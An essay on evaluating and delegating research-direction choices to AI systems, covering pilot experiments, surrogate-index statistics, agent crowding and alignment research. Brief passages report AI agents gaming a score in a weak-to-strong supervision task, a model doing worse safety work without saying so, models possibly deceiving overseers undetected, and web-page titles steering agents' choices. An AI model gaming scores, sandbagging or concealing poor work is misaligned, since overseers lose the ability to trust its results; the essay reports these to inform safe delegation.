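In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 datasets. They ranked the datasets using small models with 150 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and checked the ranking against models with 1 billion. The small models picked the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. Accuracy depended heavily on the benchmark. Results on some benchmarks were predictable with a tiny fraction of the compute, but on one the small models were barely better than chance.

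A pilot's usefulness also depends on how the tester measures success. Small models rarely solve programming problems, so counting correct solutions hardly separates the datasets. When Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability a model gave to the correct answer, results from small models predicted which dataset was better for programming about 80% of the time.

Errors in pilot results make a difference in taste harder to detect, even if they favour neither side. If pilots identify the better option 80% of the time, a system whose choices are better in 60% of disputed decisions would win only 56% of the pilots, since 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Detecting that difference takes about 540 disputed decisions, compared with 194 if pilots were always right. Pilots need so few resources that they may still be worth using.

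Some of the errors come from poor experimental design. Researchers often try to compare datasets fairly by training on all of them with identical settings. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, could reverse which of two datasets looked better. Each dataset has its own best settings, and a developer would tune them before a large run. With standard learning rates, the correlation between small-model and large-model rankings of 23 datasets was below 0.75. With much lower learning rates, it rose above 0.92.

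Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, reached a similar conclusion about model design. They could not see the regular relationship between a model's size and its performance when they tried four combinations of settings per size, but it held accurately when they tried 256. Small models are harder to tune, so a careless pilot experiment can make a good idea look bad.

Other reversals seem to reflect real differences between small and large models. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) examined how many times to repeat a limited set of training text. A model with 35 million parameters did better with 36 repetitions than with 24, but one with 80 million did better with 24. Rankings held up better in a check on fine-tuning data. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026)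 reports a correlation of 0.82 between models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

Even the large models in these studies are small compared with the leading commercial ones, so the evidence doesn't show whether pilot results hold at that larger scale. It also comes mostly from choices between datasets or settings, which are much more alike than two research directions usually are.

### Directions that a pilot undervalues

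Random errors make a pilot less sensitive, but a larger sample can make up for them. A more serious problem is that pilots systematically favour directions that produce results quickly. If one side tends to choose such directions and the other doesn't, running more pilots will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

Some ideas gain value with scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a more demanding one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the advantage was about 350-fold. Most of the other improvements tested gave modest gains that did not change with scale.

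A small pilot would have led researchers to pick the Transformer, but it would have made the advance look like a good refinement instead of the largest one of the decade. This would seriously distort an estimate of Δ, which depends on how much better the chosen direction is. Gundlach and colleagues point out that some methods might be worse at small scale and better at large scale, and a pilot would lead researchers to reject those. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks only models trained with a lot of compute do better than chance, so a pilot using them would show no difference between the options.

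The person or AI system choosing problems may also adapt to the budget. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), past progress may have favoured large training runs because developers were expanding their compute. An AI system that improves itself on fixed compute might instead find methods that get more and more out of small runs. A system that has learned from thousands of short experiments could become excellent at choosing short experiments but remain poor at choosing any other kind of work.

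Research directions that need a new instrument do even worse in a pilot. The LIGO detectors searched for gravitational waves from 2002 to 2010 and found none, then detected the first one in 2015 after a major upgrade. LIGO would have ranked below almost every other physics project on any measure of early results.

Other directions need a long build-up before a pilot can test their main benefit. The Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, opened in 1971 with seven entries. It had about 170,000 when DeepMind used them to train AlphaFold2 to predict new ones. A pilot in 1971 could have tested whether laboratories would share their data, but not whether a computer could eventually use it to predict structures.

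The biomedical search group has a milder version of this problem. It could test citation-following software within a week, but to test human oversight it would first have to recruit specialists, build an interface and train people to use it. A 40-hour budget would run out before the first specialist had corrected an answer, and the group would choose the citation software because it had no results for oversight.

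### Can better pilots remove the bias?

A defender of pilots can reply that designing an informative pilot is part of research taste. A good chooser who suspects that an idea needs scale will test it and a rival at several sizes to see whether the gap grows, instead of comparing them at one small size.

The evidence supports this reply for some questions about scale. Gundlach and colleagues themselves detected the Transformer's growing advantage using models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Lourie and colleagues used well-tuned small models to study where a Transformer should put its normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside it in a workable range. Their experiments favoured the arrangement that the field had taken years to settle on.

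In both cases, though, the researchers already knew which comparison had turned out to matter. Choosing the right trend to measure is harder in advance, and trends are easy to misread. In DataDecide, none of eight methods for extrapolating from several model sizes did better than ranking the datasets at a single size. Lourie and colleagues also warn that extrapolation compounds small errors.

A test can still reward informative pilots by scoring only the larger run that follows. Each side could get 40 GPU-hours to explore and then commit 1,000 GPU-hours to one direction. A Researcher who chased quick gains in the first stage would do worse in the second. TasteVal doesn't separate the stages this way, and its whole budget is the size of a pilot.

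The reply is weaker for new instruments and for projects that build up slowly, such as databases. A prototype can show that an instrument is likely to work, and a database's first hundred entries can show whether predictions improve as it grows. But the value of LIGO also depended on how often black holes collide, and physicists had only rough estimates of that until the full-size detectors were working.

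## Estimating long-term value from early measures

Pilot results, expert ratings and early citations all arrive years before anyone knows what a research direction was worth. Doctors testing cancer drugs can wait more than a decade to see how long patients live, so they often measure whether tumours shrink and infer the effect on survival. Economists do something similar when they judge a school programme by test scores instead of adult earnings. In a test of research taste, the treatment is letting the AI system choose the direction, the control is letting the comparator choose, and the outcome is long-term value, V.

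### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate index

A surrogate is an early measure that can replace the real outcome in a trial. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (Prentice, 1989) proposed that a measure should count as a surrogate only if a test for an effect on it is also a valid test for an effect on the real outcome. This essentially requires the surrogate to capture the whole relationship between treatment and outcome. For example, if tumour response is a surrogate for survival, then once doctors know how a patient's tumour responded, also knowing which drug the patient took should not help them predict how long the patient will live.

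A single measure rarely meets this standard, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several. Applied to research taste, their method has three steps:

1. The tester collects old research directions whose long-term value people now know, and fits a model that predicts this value from several early measures, such as pilot results, expert ratings and first-year citations.
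2. Executors carry out the AI system's and the comparator's choices for long enough to get the same early measures, and the model turns these into a predicted value for each direction.
3. The tester averages the predictions for each side and subtracts one average from the other.

The predicted value is the surrogate index:

index(s, x) = E[ V given S = s and X = x ], estimated from the old directions

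S stands for the early measures and X for whatever was fixed before the choice, such as the team and the budget. The difference between the two averages estimates Δ, the system's average lead in value, if three assumptions hold. In the table, W indicates who chose, P indicates whether a direction comes from the old records or the new test, and ⊥ means "is independent of". S₁ and V₁ are the results if the AI system chooses, and S₀ and V₀ are the results if the comparator does.

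| Assumption | In symbols | In a test of research taste |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | W ⊥ (S₀, S₁, V₀, V₁), given X | The AI's choices don't come with other advantages, such as a better team |
| Surrogacy | V ⊥ W, given S and X | Who chose affects long-term value only through the early measures |
| Comparability | V ⊥ P, given S and X | An early result predicts the same long-term value now as it did in the old records |

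Random assignment satisfies the first assumption. The tester can't check the other two with the data the method uses, because the old records contain no AI choices and the new test has no long-term outcomes yet.

### Predicting nine years from six quarters

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a case where they already knew the long-term effect. In the late 1980s, a randomised trial in Riverside, California, offered welfare recipients help with finding work and encouraged them to take any job they could get. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set Riverside's long-term results aside, fitted an index to data on 13,725 people in three other places, and used it to predict the nine-year effect from Riverside's early results.

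| Early results used | Estimate if the early effect simply lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 quarters | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 quarters | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 quarters | 10.8 | 6.5 |

With six quarters of results, the index came close to the true figure seven and a half years early. Assuming that the early effect would last gave almost twice that figure, because the programme's benefits faded.

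The first row should worry anyone who plans to use the method on research. With one quarter of results, the index gave 1.1 points, which was badly wrong despite a standard error of only 0.3. Athey and colleagues could explain the error only because they had the later results. Among people with the same first-quarter results, the programme still raised long-term employment by 5.2 points, which violates surrogacy. With six quarters of results, the remaining effect was 0.4 points and not statistically significant. Without assuming surrogacy, they could say only that the effect lay between −18.6 and +12.4 points, so most of the method's precision comes from the assumption.

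Prediction was also easier than it would be in research, because the nine-year average that the index predicts includes the first six quarters of employment. A pilot result is rarely part of a research direction's eventual value.

In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) repeated the exercise on nine trials in development economics that lasted 5 to 20 years. The index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. They found no link between this error and how accurately the index predicted outcomes in the old data. A model that fits old research directions well may therefore still give a wrong estimate for a new chooser.

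### Early measures that misled

Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so drugs that suppress these beats seemed likely to save lives. The *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) tested two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, on 1,498 patients. It included only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs worked in everyone by this early measure. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs evidently did harm that the early measure didn't capture, and the researchers could not explain how.

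A treatment can improve an early measure that is positively correlated with the long-term outcome, yet make that outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

More often, the early measure is uninformative about the treatment's long-term effect. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer. Patients with no detectable cancer left after drug treatment later relapsed or died at less than half the rate of other patients. But across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on this early measure explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on the later outcome.

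Early results could predict which research directions prove valuable and still be useless for judging whether an AI system or people choose better directions, just as a medical measure can predict which patients will recover without showing which treatments work. A correlation between early and late results across past directions shows only that early results predict a direction's value. Testing whether they can also compare choosers would require a collection of past changes in who chose, such as new review panels or funding lotteries, with early and late results for each. The lotteries so far are too few and too recent to provide this.

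An AI system could make the same mistake by picking directions that look good early for reasons unrelated to their later value. It might prefer problems with a ready-made benchmark, or topics that many people are reading about. In the biomedical search example, it might always favour software that raises scores on existing questions, even if doctors never rely on the answers.

Online companies have seen early gains reverse in this way. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, describe how Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month, but less active after two years.

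Such reversals seem to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues gathered 26 experts, most of them from online platforms, who largely agreed that short-term and long-term effects usually point the same way. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* that conclusions from 14 days of Netflix data matched those from 63 days about 95% of the time. Agreement is probably this high because most changes have little effect either way. The 14-day index identified only 65% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results.

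Reversals may also be rare because most of these tests compare small changes to the same product. The experts warned that an index works well only for the kind of experiment it was built from, and that early measures can fail when a company changes a product radically. Replacing the person who sets a research agenda is closer to a radical change.

### What a lead of 0.4 is worth

Suppose the AI system's picks score 0.4 standard deviations higher than people's picks on an early measure, and that this measure had a correlation of 0.5 with long-term value across past research directions. Each extra standard deviation on the early measure then predicts half a standard deviation of long-term value, so the implied long-term lead is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations. A direct trial would need about 390 directions on each side to detect a lead of 0.2, but detecting a lead of 0.4 on the early measure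 takes only about 100 and gives a result years sooner.

The 0.2 estimate is probably too high even if nobody has trained the system on the score. Strong teams get better early results and produce more valuable work in the end, so team quality accounts for part of the correlation. Suppose it explains a quarter of the variation in both early scores and long-term value. Among equally good teams, a score one standard deviation higher then predicts only a third of a standard deviation more value, and the implied lead falls to about 0.13.

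Leaving teams aside, the long-term lead is

long-term lead = 0.5 × 0.4 + g

where g is the average difference in value between the AI's picks and the comparator's picks that have the same early score. Surrogacy is the assumption that g is zero. To see how it can fail, suppose the early score is made up of half a direction's value plus features that raise the score without adding value, such as a fashionable topic.

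| How the AI gets its lead | From value | From other features | Early lead | g | Long-term lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in past directions | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| More from other features | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Only from other features | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |
| By giving up value for them | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The early lead is the same in every row, so the early score can't reveal which row describes the system.

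The error can also run the other way. *A review of the literature on citation impact indicators* (2015) reports that early and late citation counts correlate strongly in aggregate, but this correlation doesn't help if one side picks more work that is slow to gain citations. *New Directions in Science Emerge from Disconnection and Discord* (2021) followed 87,475 papers from 1970 and found that the citation patterns of the least novel papers levelled off within a decade, while the most novel papers were still getting new bursts of citations. If the AI system picks more novel directions than the comparator, g could be positive, and the system's early score would understate its lead.

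Measuring g requires following some of the AI's choices and some of the comparator's all the way to the horizon. Detecting a g of −0.2 would take about 290 directions on each side, which saves little compared with the direct trial. However, one good estimate of g can then correct many quick comparisons. That estimate may not apply to the next version of the system, which will probably be released before the results are in.

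### Scores that the system trained on

Training on the early score pushes a system towards the lower rows of the table. The system has to choose before the score exists, so it learns to predict the score from what is visible in a proposal. Proposals usually make it easy to see that a topic is fashionable but hard to see whether the work will matter in ten years, so training tends to teach the system more about what raises the score than about what makes research valuable.

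After such training, the score can no longer serve as a check. The system will score well whether it has learned to recognise value or only what the score rewards, and a high score hardly helps to tell which. Testing it on new directions can expose memorised answers, but doesn't fix this, because the score overrates fashionable topics there too. The citation-trained idea generator had this problem, since its graders judged ideas by the same criterion that its training had rewarded.

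Sigerson and colleagues describe a case from online platforms that they call "metric gaming". Users who are active after 7 days may also tend to be active after 60, but if a team starts sending everyone a notification every 7 days, 7-day activity rises and no longer predicts 60-day activity as it did before.

Developers can also train on a measure without meaning to. If they build ten versions of a system and release the one with the best benchmark score, they have selected for that benchmark's errors, even if none of its questions were in the training data.

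A tester should hold back at least one measure that the developers have never used and that depends on different things from the measures they did use. Peer-review scores would not be an independent check on a system trained on citations, because the judge that Tong and colleagues trained on citations also got better at predicting review scores. Both measures may reflect quality, or both may favor the same popular topics.

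### Several measures with the same error

Combining early measures helps only if their errors differ. Suppose a tester runs two pilots of every research direction, and each pilot's result has a correlation of 0.5 with long-term value. In one case the errors are independent, perhaps because one pilot has a bug and the other an unlucky dataset. In the other, both pilots use benchmarks that favour fashionable topics, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The results below assume that everything follows a bell curve.

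| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| How often the pilots agree on the better of two directions | 58% | 82% |
| How often they are right when they agree | 79% | 70% |
| Correlation of the two pilots' average with long-term value | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| The same for the average of ten pilots | 0.88 | 0.54 |

A single pilot would pick the better direction 67% of the time. The pilots with shared errors agree much more often, which makes them look more reliable, but their agreement adds only about 3 points to what one pilot already showed. For k pilots whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

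correlation of the average with value = 0.5 / √( 0.25 + 0.75 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k] )

When ρ is 0.8, this never rises above about 0.54, no matter how many pilots the tester runs, just as adding experts doesn't help if they share the same blind spots.

Common measures of research share errors. Novel papers are slow to collect citations, and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, found that such papers also typically appear in journals with a lower impact factor than expected. Early citations and journal prestige therefore both undervalue novel work. Fitting the surrogate index to long-term outcomes stops it from counting the same information twice, but it can't remove an error that all its measures share. The index needs a measure with different errors, or a direct measure of novelty, to correct a shared error.

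Luck in execution can also make an early measure look better than it is. If the same team produces both the early result and the final outcome, a lucky team will do well on both, even if the choice of direction made no difference. Sigerson and colleagues point out that this happens even in fake experiments, which have no treatment and assign users to groups at random afterwards. Their remedy is to split each experiment in two. In research, two teams could pursue each direction, and the tester would take the early measures from one and the final outcome from the other.

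### From fast fields to slow ones

In some fields, such as algorithms and small-scale machine learning, a new method may prove useful within a year or two, so a tester can compare the lead predicted from early measures with the true lead. If the index predicted a lead of 0.2 and the true lead was 0.1, g is −0.1. The tester can also check whether the system is calibrated. If it gives each of 100 directions a 20% chance of being a hit, about 20 should turn out to be hits.

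It is harder to know how these results apply to a field such as research on ageing, where outcomes can take decades. The fast and slow fields don't have to be alike in every way. *Qualifying threshold of take off stage for successfully disseminated creative ideas* (2019) reports that work takes much longer to be recognised in mathematics and the social sciences than in biomedicine, so two years of citations mean different things in each. But a tester can learn how early measures relate to value in a slow field from that field's own history, such as directions that began in the 1990s. History can't provide g, because no AI system was choosing directions then, so g has to come from the fast fields.

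Even the historical relationship can go out of date. Buyse and colleagues report that in advanced colorectal cancer, a treatment's effect on how long patients lived without their disease progressing once explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46%. More treatments had become available for patients whose cancer progressed, so survival depended less on progression. AI executors could similarly weaken the link between early results and long-term value if they make it easy to rescue a research direction after a poor start.

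Using g from fast fields would be reasonable if it were about the same across several different ones and didn't become more negative as outcomes took longer to appear. Suppose g is −0.05 for directions that resolve within six months, −0.10 for those that take a year and −0.20 for those that take two. The implied lead of 0.2 is then gone for two-year directions, and there is no reason to expect it to return for ten-year ones. If g stays near zero at all three lengths, extrapolating is more reasonable, though going from two years to twenty is still a big step.

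Training makes it riskier to rely on early measures in slow fields. Developers get the most feedback in fields where outcomes arrive quickly, so they can train a system there on real results. In slow fields, they have little to train on except early measures. A system could therefore choose problems better than people in fast fields, where testers can check the outcomes, but in slow fields only score better on the early measures.

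Some evidence suggests that one part of taste carries over between fields. Tong and colleagues trained versions of their judge only on computer science papers and tested them on other subjects. The larger Qwen3 model's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 70.9% in physics and from 79.9% to 83.3% in mathematics, a little over a third of the gain it made when trained on all fields. An older model of similar size, Qwen2.5-32B, reached 79.1% in physics after training on computer science alone, almost the same as the 79.4% it reached after training on all fields.

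Some of what a model learns about citations in one field evidently applies in others, and for the older model nearly all of it did. But the test used citations in every field, so it shows only that skill at predicting citations, which are one proxy for value, transfers between fields. A model that had learned to spot methods that many people can reuse would predict citations well in physics too, without being any better at recognising work whose value takes twenty years to become clear.

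The evidence on whether skill at choosing experiments carries over to choosing problems is less encouraging. TasteVal doesn't cover problem choice, and in SnyderBench the recent models did far better on research designs than on research questions. The test was harder for questions than for designs, so this result doesn't prove that the two skills are separate, but it gives no reason to assume that a system that has become good at one is equally good at the other.

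## Deciding how much to delegate before outcomes are known

A laboratory choosing next quarter's projects can't wait ten years to see how they turn out. It has to decide how much say to give an AI system using evidence that covers the choice of experiments fairly well but the choice of problems hardly at all.

### What laboratories delegate now

Laboratories seem to have delegated much of their research work to AI, but few of the decisions about what to research. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from AI agents inside four frontier laboratories. According to Kanke, it found no sign that any of the four was letting agents set its research priorities or spending. Agents may still have some influence, because a researcher who asks a model for ideas and follows the first one has delegated a choice, probably without anyone recording it.

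Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The 26% measures how much of the work AI performs, not the share of research directions that Claude picked, since Claude could presumably lead work whose goal a person had set.

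### Four degrees of delegation

| Degree | Evidence that would justify it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| AI suggests, people choose | Blind readers sometimes prefer its suggestions to the ideas people already had | Hours spent reading weak proposals |
| AI ranks, people choose | Its rankings predict results better than a second researcher's, on decisions picked without regard to outcome | Good directions that nobody reads because they came low on the list |
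| AI controls a fixed share of the budget | Reviewers and pilots find its picks about as feasible as people's | At most the value of that share, unless a project does harm |
| AI sets the agenda | Its picks have proved more valuable at the horizon, in several fields | Years of the whole budget, and the loss of the people who might have noticed |

Each suggestion takes little effort, but the effort adds up. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a system in which AI "principal investigators" compete for computing time. One small call for proposals drew close to a hundred, because an agent can write a proposal with almost no effort. A laboratory that asks for suggestions should limit how many it gets.

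When a system ranks a good proposal too low, the error is hard to see because people rarely read the bottom of a long list. A laboratory can check for such errors by mixing a few low-ranked proposals, unmarked, into the set people review and counting how often they pick one. People should also write down their own choice before they see the system's, so that the laboratory can tell later whether the ranking changed their choice.

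A lower degree of delegation can carry more risk than a higher one. For example, a ranking that influences every decision can put more at risk than giving the system control of 5% of the money. A fixed share also lets the laboratory compare the outcomes of the system's choices with those of its own. With suggestions and rankings, the laboratory can only guess what the rejected directions would have achieved.

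Asaria and colleagues come closest to letting AI set the agenda. A human "mayor" controls the pool of computing time and writes the calls for proposals, but assigns no tasks. The AI investigators submitted about 150 proposals, a panel of three AI judges scored them, and a few dozen received grants. The investigators were asked only to improve the pretraining of language models, and they converged on "growth", which means building a model from a smaller trained one. One group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less compute, but the groups that tested the claim don't yet agree. Asaria and colleagues haven't compared the arrangement with a central planner or with unorganised agents on the same compute, so the experiment shows that such a system can run but not that it chooses problems well.

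People also keep more control over such an agenda than it may seem, because they write the instructions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that devised their own studies. When told that "problems of the AI era" were welcome, Claude Opus 5.5 proposed 16 candidate topics, 9 of which concerned AI or AI tools. When told that the readers would be future AI agents, it proposed 37 candidates in two runs, 31 of which concerned the behaviour of language models or research practice. These are only a few runs, but a laboratory that delegates its agenda should try several wordings of the instructions and check whether the choices stay the same.

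The right amount to delegate can differ between decisions in the same laboratory. Given the TasteVal results, a laboratory could reasonably let a system choose experiments within a small machine-learning project. The evidence on choosing problems justifies only asking the system for suggestions, and perhaps giving it a small share of the budget.

### A tenth of the budget

Suppose a research institute has $40 million for 200 two-year projects and lets an AI system direct a tenth of it. The system and the institute's panel independently pick a direction for each of the 200 places, and they agree on 150. An organiser funds the system's picks in 20 of the 50 disputed places, chosen at random, and the panel's picks in the other 30. As in the randomised trial, the executors don't know who made each pick.

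If the system's picks are worth half as much as the panel's would have been, the institute loses the equivalent of 10 projects, or 5% of its output. If they are worth 25% more, it gains the equivalent of 5 projects.

| Question | What the institute can learn in two years |
|---|---|
| How often do the system and the panel disagree? | 25% of the time, give or take 6 points |
| Are the system's picks feasible? | Only a large gap would show, such as executors abandoning 8 of its 20 picks and 3 of the panel's 30 |
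| Do its picks get better early results? | A lead of about 0.8 standard deviations would probably show, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed |
| Can it predict how projects will go? | A fairly good answer, because it can forecast milestones for all 200 projects |
| Does it find more hits? | Almost nothing |

The forecasts provide the most information for the effort. Before work starts, the system and the panel each estimate how likely every funded project is to reach its milestones. That gives 200 results instead of 20, including results for 30 projects the system would have rejected. A system that can't predict which projects will stall shouldn't get a larger share, although forecasting milestones is not the same as judging long-term value.

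Hits are too rare to show whether the system chooses better than the panel. If 10% of the panel's picks eventually become hits, a system of equal skill would get four or more hits from 20 picks about 13% of the time, and a system twice as good would average four. Most hits also won't be recognisable yet after two years.

The institute should decide beforehand what it will do with the results. If executors abandon far more of the system's picks than of people's, the institute could go back to asking the system for suggestions. If the system's picks do about as well as people's, the evidence supports another round at 10%, with a larger share only for the kinds of project whose value shows within two years. Five such rounds would reduce the smallest detectable lead to about 0.36 standard deviations, but the institute would probably have replaced the system several times by then. The result would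 then apply to a policy of using the best system available rather than to any one model.

Ten institutes could compare AI and human picks sooner by pooling their results. Together they would have 200 AI picks and 300 human ones, enough to detect a doubling of the hit rate from 10% to 20% once the hits are known. But this works only if the institutes pick different problems. If all ten use the same model, many of the 200 AI picks may be the same few ideas.

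### When many groups ask the same model

When many groups follow the same model, each group's choice is worth less, even if the model's judgement is excellent. Suppose ten groups can each back one direction. The model's top-ranked direction has a 30% chance of working, nine others have a 20% chance each, and a direction works or fails regardless of which group tries it. If all ten groups follow the model, they have a 30% chance of making one discovery. If each group backs a different direction, they have a 91% chance of at least one discovery and can expect about two on average.

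Each group on its own still does better by following the model, so a test that compares one pair of choices at a time would put the model ahead. Δ measures the value of a choice with everyone else's choices held fixed, but a funder that advises a whole field needs to know what happens when everyone follows the advice.

Recent experiments suggest that AI agents often choose the same research projects as each other. Fantl (2026), in *Dear autonomous researcher*, reports that when 120 agents each chose an AI safety project, their choices overlapped as much as if they had been split evenly over about 60 projects. Any two agents would then have a one in 60 chance of choosing the same project, so about 119 pairs would overlap. Fantl also reports that people spread out far more.

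Agents may crowd onto the same problems partly because they prefer the obvious next step. In the experiments Kanke collected, 44% of the agents' proposals also appeared on lists of obvious follow-ups that models had written from the same paper, and only 5% opened a new direction. In a larger study, summarised in *A new paper says AI research agents make science narrower, not broader*, Yixuan Tang and Yi Yang analysed 37,802 ideas from six AI models. The ideas clustered more tightly than human papers from the same areas.

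Letting agents see each other's choices can make crowding worse. In *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations* (2026), agents that saw which papers earlier agents had selected chose a narrower range. Papers randomly assigned initial popularity later attracted many more selections.

Shared notes don't reliably prevent duplication either. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents working on software that reads XML files. Two of them built the same two features within 13 minutes of each other, and neither second version improved the best score. For the second feature, one agent had checked the notes just before the other posted its claim. Part of this inefficiency is normal in teamwork. In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that ten times as many agents on a task are worth only three to five times as much.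 If that rate held, a hundred times as many would be worth 9 to 25 times as much.

Some duplication is useful, because a second group can catch the first group's mistake or succeed where the first was unlucky. But the groups should decide in advance to repeat work.

Fantl's remedy is a weighted lottery. Each agent lists several options, weights each by how promising it is, and lets a random number generator pick one, repeating the process until it reaches a single project. This way, the 120 agents were as spread out as if each had picked at random from about 890 equally likely projects, with about eight pairs choosing the same project. Listing options and then taking the favourite made no clear difference, so the spread came from the random draw.

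The lottery sometimes assigns an agent a project that the agent considers second-rate, and Fantl could not measure how much is lost as a result. The lottery makes most sense for a field with many agents and several similarly promising options. A group working alone on a problem where one option is clearly best should choose that option.

Fantl's work also shows a risk in delegating to agents that search the web. Changing only the title of a web page that recommended the lottery raised the share of GPT-6 Astra agents that used it from 4 of 20 to 15 of 16. Someone who wanted more work on their own topic could presumably influence agents in the same way.

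### Does slow verification matter?

How far to delegate also depends on how much of a field's progress comes from decisions whose results arrive quickly. One view is that nearly all progress in AI development comes from such decisions. A laboratory tries thousands of changes, learns within days which ones work, and keeps those, so a system that gets more from each GPU-hour speeds up AI development as a whole and may never need to choose well among projects that take ten years to show results.

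Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste. If setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can direct much more research. At 5%, for instance, a researcher could direct up to 20 times as much, if computing power allowed.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an assessment METR carried out at Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research work by AI probably caused most of the increase. It observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. If METR is right, AI has sped up progress considerably while people still set the research agenda.

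Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI-driven research seriously but object that most evaluations of it use tasks where success is easy to verify. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own two case studies, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents wrote. This is enough to show that the agents failed at something benchmarks miss, but not that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which would show whether it is.

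The two sides disagree less than they appear to, because AI could double the pace of measurable progress and still write poor papers on open-ended questions. They disagree about whether a laboratory can keep advancing by accumulating quick gains or will eventually depend on ideas that look unremarkable in a short test. The Transformer supports both sides, since a small experiment would have favoured it but greatly understated its value. For a company that wants more capable models over the next year or two, the case for short tasks seems stronger. It is weak in medicine and other fields where important results take years.

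Experts can check the facts and feasibility behind a choice straight away, so others would say that slow outcomes matter less than Kapoor and colleagues suppose. But the decisive reason for a bold choice is often a prediction, such as that a method will keep improving with scale, and experts can't check that yet.

Checking the system's reasons is therefore better for rejecting bad proposals than for confirming bold ones. A laboratory could let experts veto a pick if they write down a specific error in it, without requiring them to agree that each pick is the best.

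### Alignment research

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, is the hardest case. Baig and colleagues point out that detecting deception requires working out what a model believes and intends, and that alignment research often involves forecasting the risks of future systems. The value of a research direction may therefore depend on a system that doesn't exist yet.

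Waiting may not reveal a direction's long-term value either. Suppose a laboratory develops a method to stop a future model from deceiving its overseers, applies it, and sees no deception. The method may have worked, the model may never have been inclined to deceive anyone, or the model may be deceiving them successfully. If developers build a different kind of model from the one the method was designed for, the method never gets tested. And if the method fails badly enough, nobody may be able to use the lesson. The surrogate index can't help, because it needs old directions whose long-term value people already know.

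One response is to use a measurable substitute for an alignment problem. Anthropic had a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on training a stronger model with supervision from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. The agents got a score for each submitted solution, and some found ways to game it. Limiting the number of submissions made the agents use them more carefully, but the same tricks still appeared. Even a high score earned without gaming wouldn't establish whether the substitute problem resembles the real one.

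General ability is also a poor guide to how much to delegate. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored close to chance on TASTE. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, so a poor choice by an AI system may not be an honest error.

Delegating too little is also risky, because people who make every decision themselves might choose better directions but finish too late. Baig and colleagues suggest that automating safety research might become necessary if AI development outpaces people's ability to manage its risks.

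A laboratory can delegate more where results are easier to check. One reproducible example is enough to show that a safety method fails on a current model, whereas it may be impossible to show that the method will work on every future model. A laboratory could therefore let a system control part of the budget for finding flaws in existing methods, because people can verify each success within days. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) offers some support for this approach. In its twelve-week experiment, 35 human laboratories set the topics and budgets for 936 agents. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but they produced few new ideas.

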